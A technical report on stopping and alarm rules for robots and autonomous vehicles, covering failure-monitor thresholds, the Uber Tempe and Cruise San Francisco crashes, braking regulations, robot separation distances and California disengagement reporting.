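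### Missing outcomes after an abort

In Jadhav and colleagues' main tests, SFF recorded its alarms but never stopped the robot, so the outcome of every episode was known. If an alarm aborts an episode, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, and the threshold rule no longer works as designed.

If a robot aborts at every alarm, its only successes are episodes without alarms. An operator who applies the rule only to these successes lowers the threshold by 0.005 after each one and never raises it. Twenty successes take it from 0.70 to 0.60, more episodes cross it, and this continues until the robot aborts nearly everything. Treating each abort as a failure is worse, because SFF would also refit its score to failures that may not have happened.

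Treating every abort as a false alarm causes the opposite error. The threshold would settle where aborts make up 10% of all aborts and successes without an alarm. If 40 of 100 episodes would fail, at most 60 could succeed without an alarm, so there would be fewer than 7 aborts. At least 33 of the 40 failures would go ahead.

One solution is to let a random sample of flagged episodes continue and give them more weight. If the robot continues after half of its alarms, each false alarm it observes counts twice, and the threshold rises by 0.09 instead of 0.045. On average, the rule then behaves as if every outcome had been observed. Zhao and colleagues' weighting relies on the same principle. Jadhav and colleagues simulated a robot that stops at half of its alarms and found little effect on the ranking, with changes in AUROC between −0.019 and +0.002. But they withheld the missing outcomes only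 when refitting the last layer, so the test doesn't show that the threshold would stay in place.

The drawback is that half of the failures the monitor catches then happen anyway. This may be acceptable for a robot that folds towels, but not for one that might strike a person. Continuing after only 5% of alarms would be safer, but each observed false alarm would count 20 times and raise the threshold by 0.9, almost its whole range. Cutting the step from 0.05 to 0.0025 would bring that increase back to 0.045. However, the bound would grow from 21/N to about 420/N, so the robot would need 20 times as many episodes to reach the same bound, which would hold only on average over the random choices.

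Theoretical work on online prediction has reached similar conclusions about missing feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most online conformal methods assume the correct answer appears after every case, and develops one that needs less feedback. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses partial feedback to set a rule for when a model should decline to answer. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers the case where predictions never reveal the outcome, so the system must sometimes give up a prediction to obtain it. The total excess loss, compared with the best fixed threshold, then grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over T cases, so halving the average excess loss takes eight times as many cases.

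A robot that asks for help has the reverse problem. The person's answer shows which action was right, but when the robot acts alone, it may never learn that another action was better. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) studies systems that get feedback only when they decline to decide. Over T cases, its method keeps both mistakes and needless refusals to roughly the square root of T, so halving their rate per case takes about four times as many cases.

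A pause followed by a human check reveals more about false alarms than an abort does. If the operator lets the robot continue after the check, the outcome shows whether the alarm was false. In ARMADA, operators take over instead, so the only evidence of a false alarm is their judgement that the robot had been working normally.

In simulation, researchers can recover the missing outcomes. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy at regular points in 1,562 episodes. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these states, either letting the policy carry on or first running a scripted recovery in which the arm stopped, released any object it held, and retracted. One VLA failed in 66 of 481 altered tasks. In 14 of these failures, there was at least one point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded at least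 half the time. Including continuations that began with the scripted recovery raised the number to 34. An alarm that triggered an abort at such a point would have ended an attempt that still had a fair chance of success.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a robot can tolerate if every alarm means stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate below 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and tasks, or the robot would do better without it. Successes outnumbered failures by about six to one in the 481 tasks, so a 3% rate means about one needless reset for every five failures. The calculation counts only time and resets, because every failure in the simulations ended at the time limit without damage. More false alarms could be acceptable for a robot that can break things,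 but SFF's 10% target would be too high for one that only runs out of time.

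## Two robotaxi crashes in which the rule for stopping failed

A needless stop by a simulated robot arm wastes some time and requires a reset, but on a public road, both stopping and failing to stop can injure people. In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected an emergency but delayed hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company backed by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it as it pulled over. Both companies had set their rules for stopping in advance, Uber mainly with numbers and Cruise mainly with categories.

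### Detections and classifications in Tempe

The Uber vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system's later classifications of her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

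| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
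| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the past positions. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore had no record of her movement and treated her as stationary. When it kept the same class long enough to detect some movement, it assumed that she was travelling along the next lane, not crossing it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not programmed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for that to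 work.

### The suppressed second

Uber's software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk). It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

The vehicle slowed from 43.2 mph to 40.5 mph during that second, but only because it was approaching a planned turn. At an average of 41.85 mph (61.4 feet per second), it covered about 61 feet (19 metres) without emergency braking, going from about 73 feet from the point of impact to about 12.

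Under the next rule, the software would brake up to the two limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the suppression alone would have changed little. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision required more braking than the limits allowed, so the software would still have sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, just one second sooner. The table gives estimates of what harder braking from that moment could have achieved, using the NTSB's speeds and assuming that the brakes respond instantly.

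| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Braking up to Uber's limits | About 30 mph |
| Same maximum force, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | About 22 mph |
| Full braking at once, at the 0.92 g that police calculated for this vehicle and road | Stops about 5 feet short |

The jerk limit matters so much because, at 5 m/s³, braking takes more than a second to reach 7 m/s². Real brakes need a moment to respond, so even full braking might not have stopped the vehicle in time. But a slower vehicle also arrives later, which gives a pedestrian more time to walk clear.

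Volvo found this effect when it simulated the crash with the car's factory emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The factory brake would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a test-track reconstruction with a dummy, the factory brake also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed. Uber and Volvo switched it off because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands.

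### Why Uber held the brakes back

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because false alarms would make the vehicle perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Such manoeuvres can also be dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not attribute these rear-end crashes to needless braking, but they show how often a following driver fails to stop in time. Cruise later recalled its software over unexpected braking, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* identifies the same risk of a rear-end collision.

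True emergencies are also rare, so even a low false-alarm rate could make most emergency alarms false. A system that changed its classification of one person several times in four seconds would probably have raised many false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, where errors are expected. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The case for suppression is weak by then, because the software has already spent a second checking the hazard and found it still there.

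Braking earlier and more gently, without waiting for certainty, would have made false alarms less harmful. The repeated reclassification was a sign that the software had not reliably identified what was ahead, much as disagreement between a robot arm's successive plans can warn of failure. Braking at half of Uber's braking limit from 3.8 seconds before impact would have stopped the vehicle in time, even with the original jerk limit. A rule that slowed the vehicle whenever a nearby object kept changing class would have caused many needless slowdowns, but each would have surprised following drivers less than an emergency stop.

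### The operator as a backup

Action suppression relied on the operator to take over within one second, but the software sounded no alert when that second began. One second was also too short for someone who had not already seen the hazard. In an analysis of the San Francisco crash, released by Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent says people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

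The NTSB calculated that, even without the alert, an operator watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. The last glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

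Uber had made such lapses more likely and harder to catch. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. It recorded the operators on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and research cited by the NTSB shows that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. The cost rule's r, the chance of failure after asking a person, was therefore much higher than Uber assumed in its design.

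The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by the phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB found that the braking rules increased the risk, but did not include them in its statement of probable cause.

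Perception probably mattered more than any of the numbers. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the new version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before, which prevented the collision. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other surprises. Still, with four seconds to brake, neither the suppression nor the limits on force would have made a difference. They did in Tempe because perception was late and the operator was looking away, but an emergency brake is meant for times when the other safeguards fail.

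Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed both the braking rules and the conditions in which they applied:

- It shortened the suppression in stages and then removed it, and it allowed hard braking to lessen a crash.
- It raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and kept Volvo's emergency brake switched on, after changing the frequency of its own radars.
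- The software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Two people rode in each vehicle, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, separate from the development team, took charge of training and operational safety.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. Stopping from 25 mph takes less than a third of the distance of stopping from 45 mph, so the software had more time to confirm a hazard before it needed to brake hard. The result doesn't establish that the same rule would work at 45 mph.

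### A stop and then a pullover in San Francisco

In the Cruise crash, a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. She landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, which according to Exponent was the last moment at which braking could have prevented the collision. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

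The car's collision detection system registered a collision when its combined sensor data crossed what Exponent calls a "dynamic threshold". This threshold worked, but the system made an error in the next step, when it chose a response based on the type of object, the location of the impact and the estimated severity. After a frontal collision of this kind, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, whereas after a side collision it would pull over to the edge of the road in an "outermost lane stop".

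The system located the impact using the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors that supplied this position detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane. The system inferred that she was beside the car, although she was in front of it. The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting her, stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, and moved off again to pull over.

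The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have had to move to pull over. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

The car finally stopped because of a check for mechanical faults, which did not depend on recognizing that a person was under the car. The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop. It came to rest three seconds later.

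Unlike in Tempe, unstable classification did not affect the outcome. When Cruise's system chose a response to a collision, it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the rule allowed the car to drive on even after what the software took to be a side collision with a pedestrian. The perception system misjudged the woman's position, and the rule relied on that position without checking whether the space under the car was clear.

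### The case for pulling over

Pulling over has advantages after most collisions because a car that stays in a traffic lane can block other vehicles or cause a second crash. Cruise already had a reputation for obstructing traffic. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive describes complaints about stranded Cruise cars from almost the start of the service in summer 2022, and accusations that the cars interfered with emergency vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the purpose of the manoeuvre as minimizing safety risks and other disruption after a collision.

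Dragging a person, however, is far worse than blocking a lane. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is under or against it is below 0.1%. When a car has just hit a possible pedestrian and lost track of them, its data can't justify an estimate that low, whichever side its software assigns the impact to. Even if dragging were only 50 times as bad and the chance were 5%, the car should still stay put.

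A longer pause would also have let a person help. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who could advise the car from elsewhere, were in contact with it at the time, but it stood still for less than a tenth of a second, too briefly for anyone to object. In notes from Cruise's later review, two of the staff recalled that the car moved after the first impact, and one could "see and hear bumps". Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with regulators, could not interview them to confirm this. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

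### The recall and the changes at Cruise

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023, after spending about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out how often the error might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen this way once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would have had to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. Ordinary road testing was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault, but a test with a dummy lying in front of the car might have revealed it sooner.

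Cruise remedied the problem by updating the collision detection system. With the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. The recall filing does not give the new criteria. Cruise may have improved the estimate of where an impact occurs, or programmed the car to stay stopped whenever that estimate is uncertain. The first change would leave the car vulnerable to other errors in locating an impact, while the second would protect against many of them but block traffic more often.

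There is less evidence about Cruise's safety culture than about Uber's. The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates. Exponent worked for Cruise, relied on data supplied by Cruise, and excluded safety culture from its review. Quinn Emanuel also left the assessment of the cars' safety to others. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. So no investigator has published a finding on why Cruise approved the pullover rule, or on whether anyone there had considered a person under the car.

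Quinn Emanuel found serious failures in how Cruise handled the aftermath. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's staff did not mention this in their first meetings with regulators and relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment but did not find that employees had set out to mislead the regulators.

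California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24, 2023, and the company paused driverless operations everywhere two days later. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company then cut its workforce by 24% (Koopman, 2024). Cruise kept testing cars with human drivers behind the wheel and installed the new collision software in those cars first.

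## Stopping rules set on distance, time and force

Uber and Cruise each chose their own stopping rules, and outsiders learned the details only after the crashes. The main alternative to private company limits and confidence thresholds is a public regulation or standard that bases the trigger on a physical quantity. For example, a car may have to brake hard once gentle braking can no longer prevent a collision, or a robot arm may have to stop when a person comes within two metres.

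Triggers set on distance, time or force are easier to test, audit and compare than confidence thresholds. Two metres is the same distance for every maker, but 90% confidence from one model may mean something different from 90% from another. A tester can measure the distance without access to the software, and can repeat the test after an update. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US vehicle standards, reports a similar argument from the National Transportation Safety Board. The board warned that any capability beyond the tested range is only presumed unless a test or an explicit requirement covers it.

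### Lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without driver input, on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It came into force in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h and has been 130 km/h since January 2023.

One of its rules applies when a slower car cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if

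**time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s**

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars, and the time to collision is the gap between them divided by v. The measurement takes place when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The rule assumes that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 110 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. The difference is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, so the limit is 11.1/12 + 0.35 = 1.28 seconds, or a gap of 14.2 m. A car needs this gap if it does nothing for 0.35 seconds, closing 3.9 m, and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, closing another 10.3 m. The rule requires the system to prevent a collision if the gap is 20 m but not if it is 10 m, though even then the system is still not allowed to switch itself off.

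The formula defines which collisions the system must prevent, and manufacturers may make it brake earlier. A separate threshold triggers hard braking. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. For a stationary obstacle, ignoring brake delay, the system reaches this threshold 28 m away at 60 km/h and 130 m away at 130 km/h. Uber's software did nearly the opposite, suppressing braking for one second when it detected a need to brake hard.

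The regulation also sets times for handing control back to the driver, which it calls a "transition demand".

1. The system shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration.
2. Within 4 seconds, it must escalate the warning and include a vibration or similar physical signal, unless the car is stationary.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system starts to bring the car to a stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, it may start at once.
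4. It normally aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Once stopped, the car may not move off again without manual input.

The car must give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond, and it may wait longer before stopping. Uber's operator had one second to respond. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed for 10 seconds travels 361 m, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 m, so the request must come at least 524 m before the exit.

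### Emergency braking under FMVSS 127

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 covers automatic emergency braking in ordinary US cars and light trucks driven by a person. The current text, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires the car to warn the driver and then brake automatically to avoid touching the object ahead. The main tests in which the driver does not brake are as follows.

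| Object ahead | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h | Daylight |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult walking along the car's path | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

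In further tests at 70 to 100 km/h with stationary and slower cars ahead, the driver also brakes moderately. The system must also operate at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians, but it doesn't have to avoid contact above the test speeds.

An example from NHTSA shows why braking at high speeds is worthwhile even when it can't prevent a crash. At 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.7 g has to start about 37 m from a stationary car to avoid hitting it, or 1.66 seconds before it would otherwise hit. At 145 km/h, braking from the same 37 m only reduces the speed to 119 km/h, but NHTSA estimates this cuts the probability of a death from almost 20% to 6.8%.

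Two tests check for false alarms, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The car fails either test if the system adds 0.25 g or more of braking to whatever the driver applies. This limits how hard the system brakes in a false alarm, not how often it does so, so a car that briefly braked at 0.2 g for every steel plate would pass. A car could also pass both tests but brake for shadows, overhead signs or vehicles in the next lane.

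Honda and Volkswagen told NHTSA that the risk of false braking rises with speed. Honda explained that the sensors have to detect objects further away, where the camera has fewer pixels per object and position errors are larger. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 80 km/h needs about four times as much room to stop as one at 40 km/h. At four times the distance, an object covers about a sixteenth as many pixels.

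Several carmakers also objected that the no-contact requirement would make the system brake while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. The table below compares braking at 0.7 g with a 2 m swerve at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The times show how long remains before impact if speed stays constant.

| Speed | Latest moment to brake | Latest moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
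| 50 km/h | 1.0 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.6 s | 0.9 s |

At 30 km/h, the system can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve, so it brakes only when a crash is otherwise almost certain. At 80 km/h, it has to brake 0.7 seconds before that point, so it will make an emergency stop for some drivers who were about to change lanes. Better sensors would not solve this, because the uncertainty is about what the driver will do next. The carmakers' objection is therefore valid, but drivers who aren't about to swerve need the earlier braking.

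### Legal status in late 2026

FMVSS 127 is in force, but carmakers don't have to comply yet. After NHTSA issued it in 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group that includes General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, sued to block it. The group called the standard "practically impossible with available technology" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*, 2025). The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the standard, and the case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

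Most new vehicles must comply from September 1, 2029. Despite its title, NHTSA's press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, announced only a proposal to move that date to September 1, 2031. The agency justified the proposal by saying that model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it asked for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change "an unnecessary delay".

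Almost all new cars already have automatic braking, so the dispute is over how well it must work. Twenty carmakers have now met a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all their US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

### Unexpected braking in Honda cars

These systems are common enough that drivers' complaints give some evidence about false alarms. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). In April 2024, it widened the investigation to about 3 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. By then, the totals were 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries (Carrier Management,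 2024). A separate NHTSA investigation covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reported incidents, 3 crashes and 8 people injured (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*).

These figures amount to about 1 report per 1,000 vehicles in the larger investigation and 1.6 per 1,000 in the smaller one. If each of the 3 million cars had travelled 40,000 miles, drivers would have complained about once every 42 million miles. False braking is probably much more common than that, since most drivers who experience it won't write to a regulator, though some complaints may describe correct braking for a hazard the driver hadn't seen. Even if only one false activation in a hundred led to a complaint, a false activation would occur only once every 420,000 miles, and a track test with a steel plate and two parked cars would be unlikely to reveal the cause.

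Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. But according to NHTSA, many complainants said Honda dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. This slightly weakens the case for physical triggers, because a tester can repeat an approach to a steel plate as often as necessary but can't easily recreate the combination of light, road and traffic in which a sensor once misidentified something as a car.

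An engineering analysis is a step that NHTSA must take before it can demand a recall, so the upgrades do not establish a defect.

The complaints also don't show that automatic braking does more harm than good. Harris and colleagues cite NHTSA's estimate that FMVSS 127 would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. If all of the roughly 280 million light vehicles in the US produced injuries at the rate reported for the 3 million Hondas, the total would be about 8,700 incidents over the several years the Hondas had been on the road, compared with more than 24,000 injuries prevented every year. Under-reporting could narrow that gap considerably, which is a good reason for NHTSA to collect better data.

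### Separation distance for a robot arm

Industrial robots also have stopping rules based on distance. The second part of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for these robots, includes rules for working near people that ISO had previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. Under one of the permitted methods, the robot must stop before an approaching person can reach it. The designer calculates a protective separation distance by adding up everything that can reduce the gap before the robot stops.

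The example in the table is a hypothetical arm moving at 1 m/s. Its sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. If the system doesn't measure how fast a person is moving, the designer assumes the person is walking briskly, at 1.6 m/s, directly towards the arm.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the system reacts and the arm stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s | 0.80 m |
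| Arm moves while the system reacts | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 1.0 m/s × 0.4 s ÷ 2 | 0.20 m |
| Person reaches forward before the sensor detects them | allowance | 0.85 m |
| Errors in the measured positions of person and arm | allowance | 0.15 m |
| **Total** | | **2.10 m** |

If a person comes closer than 2.10 m, the arm must stop or slow down. When the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and its stopping time is also halved, this distance falls to 1.58 m, so an arm that slows as someone approaches can keep working for longer. False alarms are also less disruptive because the arm first slows down instead of abandoning its task.

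Another method allows contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for different parts of the body. For steady pressure, as when a robot arm traps someone against a surface, the limits are 140 newtons for a hand and 65 for the face. The robot can detect contact from the load on its joints, so it doesn't need a camera to find the person.

### The detection threshold behind the distance

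None of these rules mentions a confidence score, but they can still depend on a confidence threshold. A car can measure its distance to a pedestrian only after its software has detected something there, and that software has a threshold for accepting a group of pixels or laser reflections as a real object. Regulation 157 defines a sensor's detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", but gives no percentage for "reliably". FMVSS 127 requires braking when a collision is "imminent", which also depends on what the system detects ahead.

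Regulation 157 similarly requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The time limit is exact, but the system still needs a criterion for identifying a blink in camera images.

A stricter detection threshold delays the response because the system has to wait for more evidence. In NHTSA's example, a car at 80 km/h must start braking 37 m from a stationary car to avoid hitting it. If its software takes another 0.3 seconds to confirm the detection, the car travels 6.7 m further before braking and hits the stationary car at about 32 km/h. For the robot arm, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m to the separation distance, because the person and the arm can both keep moving. If a camera system taking ten images a second needed three more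 images to confirm a person, the distance would increase from 2.10 m to 2.88 m.

A physical rule therefore limits where the designer can set the detection threshold, though the system still needs one. A car fails the no-contact tests in FMVSS 127 if its threshold is so strict that it recognizes the dummy too late, and it fails the steel plate test if its threshold is so loose that it brakes hard for flat metal. A robot designer who wants more certainty has to provide more space. A team that picks a confidence threshold of 0.9 for a robot arm without testing the consequences has no similar constraint.

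The value of these limits depends on the tests used to check them. FMVSS 127 specifies the dummies, the plate, the dry road and the lighting, so a maker can adjust its software until it recognizes those objects well. A threshold that works for a standard dummy may be wrong for a person pushing a bicycle.

### Independent sensors and certified safety functions

Engineers have two good replies to this objection. The first is to use several sensors that fail for different reasons. Suppose the sensors' errors are independent, and each sensor misses 1 of every 100 obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 clear scenes.

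| The car brakes when | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor detects an obstacle | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| either of two sensors does | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| both of two sensors do | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| at least two of three sensors do | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

With two sensors, as with FIPER's two scores, the designer can reduce missed obstacles only by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A majority vote among three sensors reduces both without changing the individual thresholds. But real errors are rarely independent. If fog hides 1 obstacle in 1,000 from all three sensors, the vote misses about 1.3 in 1,000, more than four times the figure in the table. The sensors also have to operate without interfering with each other. Uber switched off Volvo's independent emergency brake partly because the two systems' radars interfered.

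The second reply is to have a simple, certified safety function, separate from the learned model, trigger the stop. In a factory, this is often a laser scanner that monitors a zone on the floor. Robot safety functions commonly have to meet "performance level d", which means averaging less than one dangerous fault per million hours. That figure covers equipment faults, not a learned detector's failure to recognize a person who is crouching or carrying a large box.

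The scanner largely avoids this gap because it doesn't have to recognize people. It stops the robot for anything in the zone that reflects enough light, whether a technician or a trolley. Its detection threshold applies to reflected light, which a laboratory can test with a dark target. The designer accepts every false alarm from a trolley so that the scanner misses very few people. This is reasonable in a factory, where managers can keep trolleys out of the zone and a stop delays production by a few seconds.

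On a public road, the same policy would make a car brake for steel plates, drifting plastic bags and parked cars. A car has to distinguish harmless objects from dangerous ones, so its designers need a recognition threshold. They can add simple physical checks as a backup, but those that need the least recognition tend to act late. A robot's force limit takes effect only after contact, and Cruise's wheel-speed check stopped the car only after it had dragged the woman.

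## What California's disengagement records show

Outsiders rarely learn how often an autonomous vehicle on a real road needs a person to take over, but California collected such records for more than a decade. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report disengagements, in which automated driving ends and a person takes over because of a failure or a safety concern.

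Miles per disengagement depends on how well a car drives, but also on how much doubt it takes to end automated driving and how serious an event has to be before the company reports it. Journalists and campaigners nevertheless treat the figure as a score for driving quality. In April 2026, the DMV replaced disengagement reports with other measures, one of which has its own numeric threshold.

### What companies had to report

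The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old legal definition of a disengagement. Deactivating the autonomous mode counted as one if it followed a detected failure of the technology, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In a driverless car, it counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation. Companies reported their mileage and the circumstances of each disengagement once a year.

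It takes judgement to decide whether safety required a takeover. A test driver who grabs the wheel when a cyclist wobbles may have prevented a collision or may just have been nervous. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement.

The DMV has described the rule more broadly than the legal definition does. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". If a driver switches the system off to turn into a depot, with no failure and nobody in danger, the event falls outside the legal definition but inside the DMV's description. Two companies reporting honestly could therefore have kept very different counts, depending on which version they followed.

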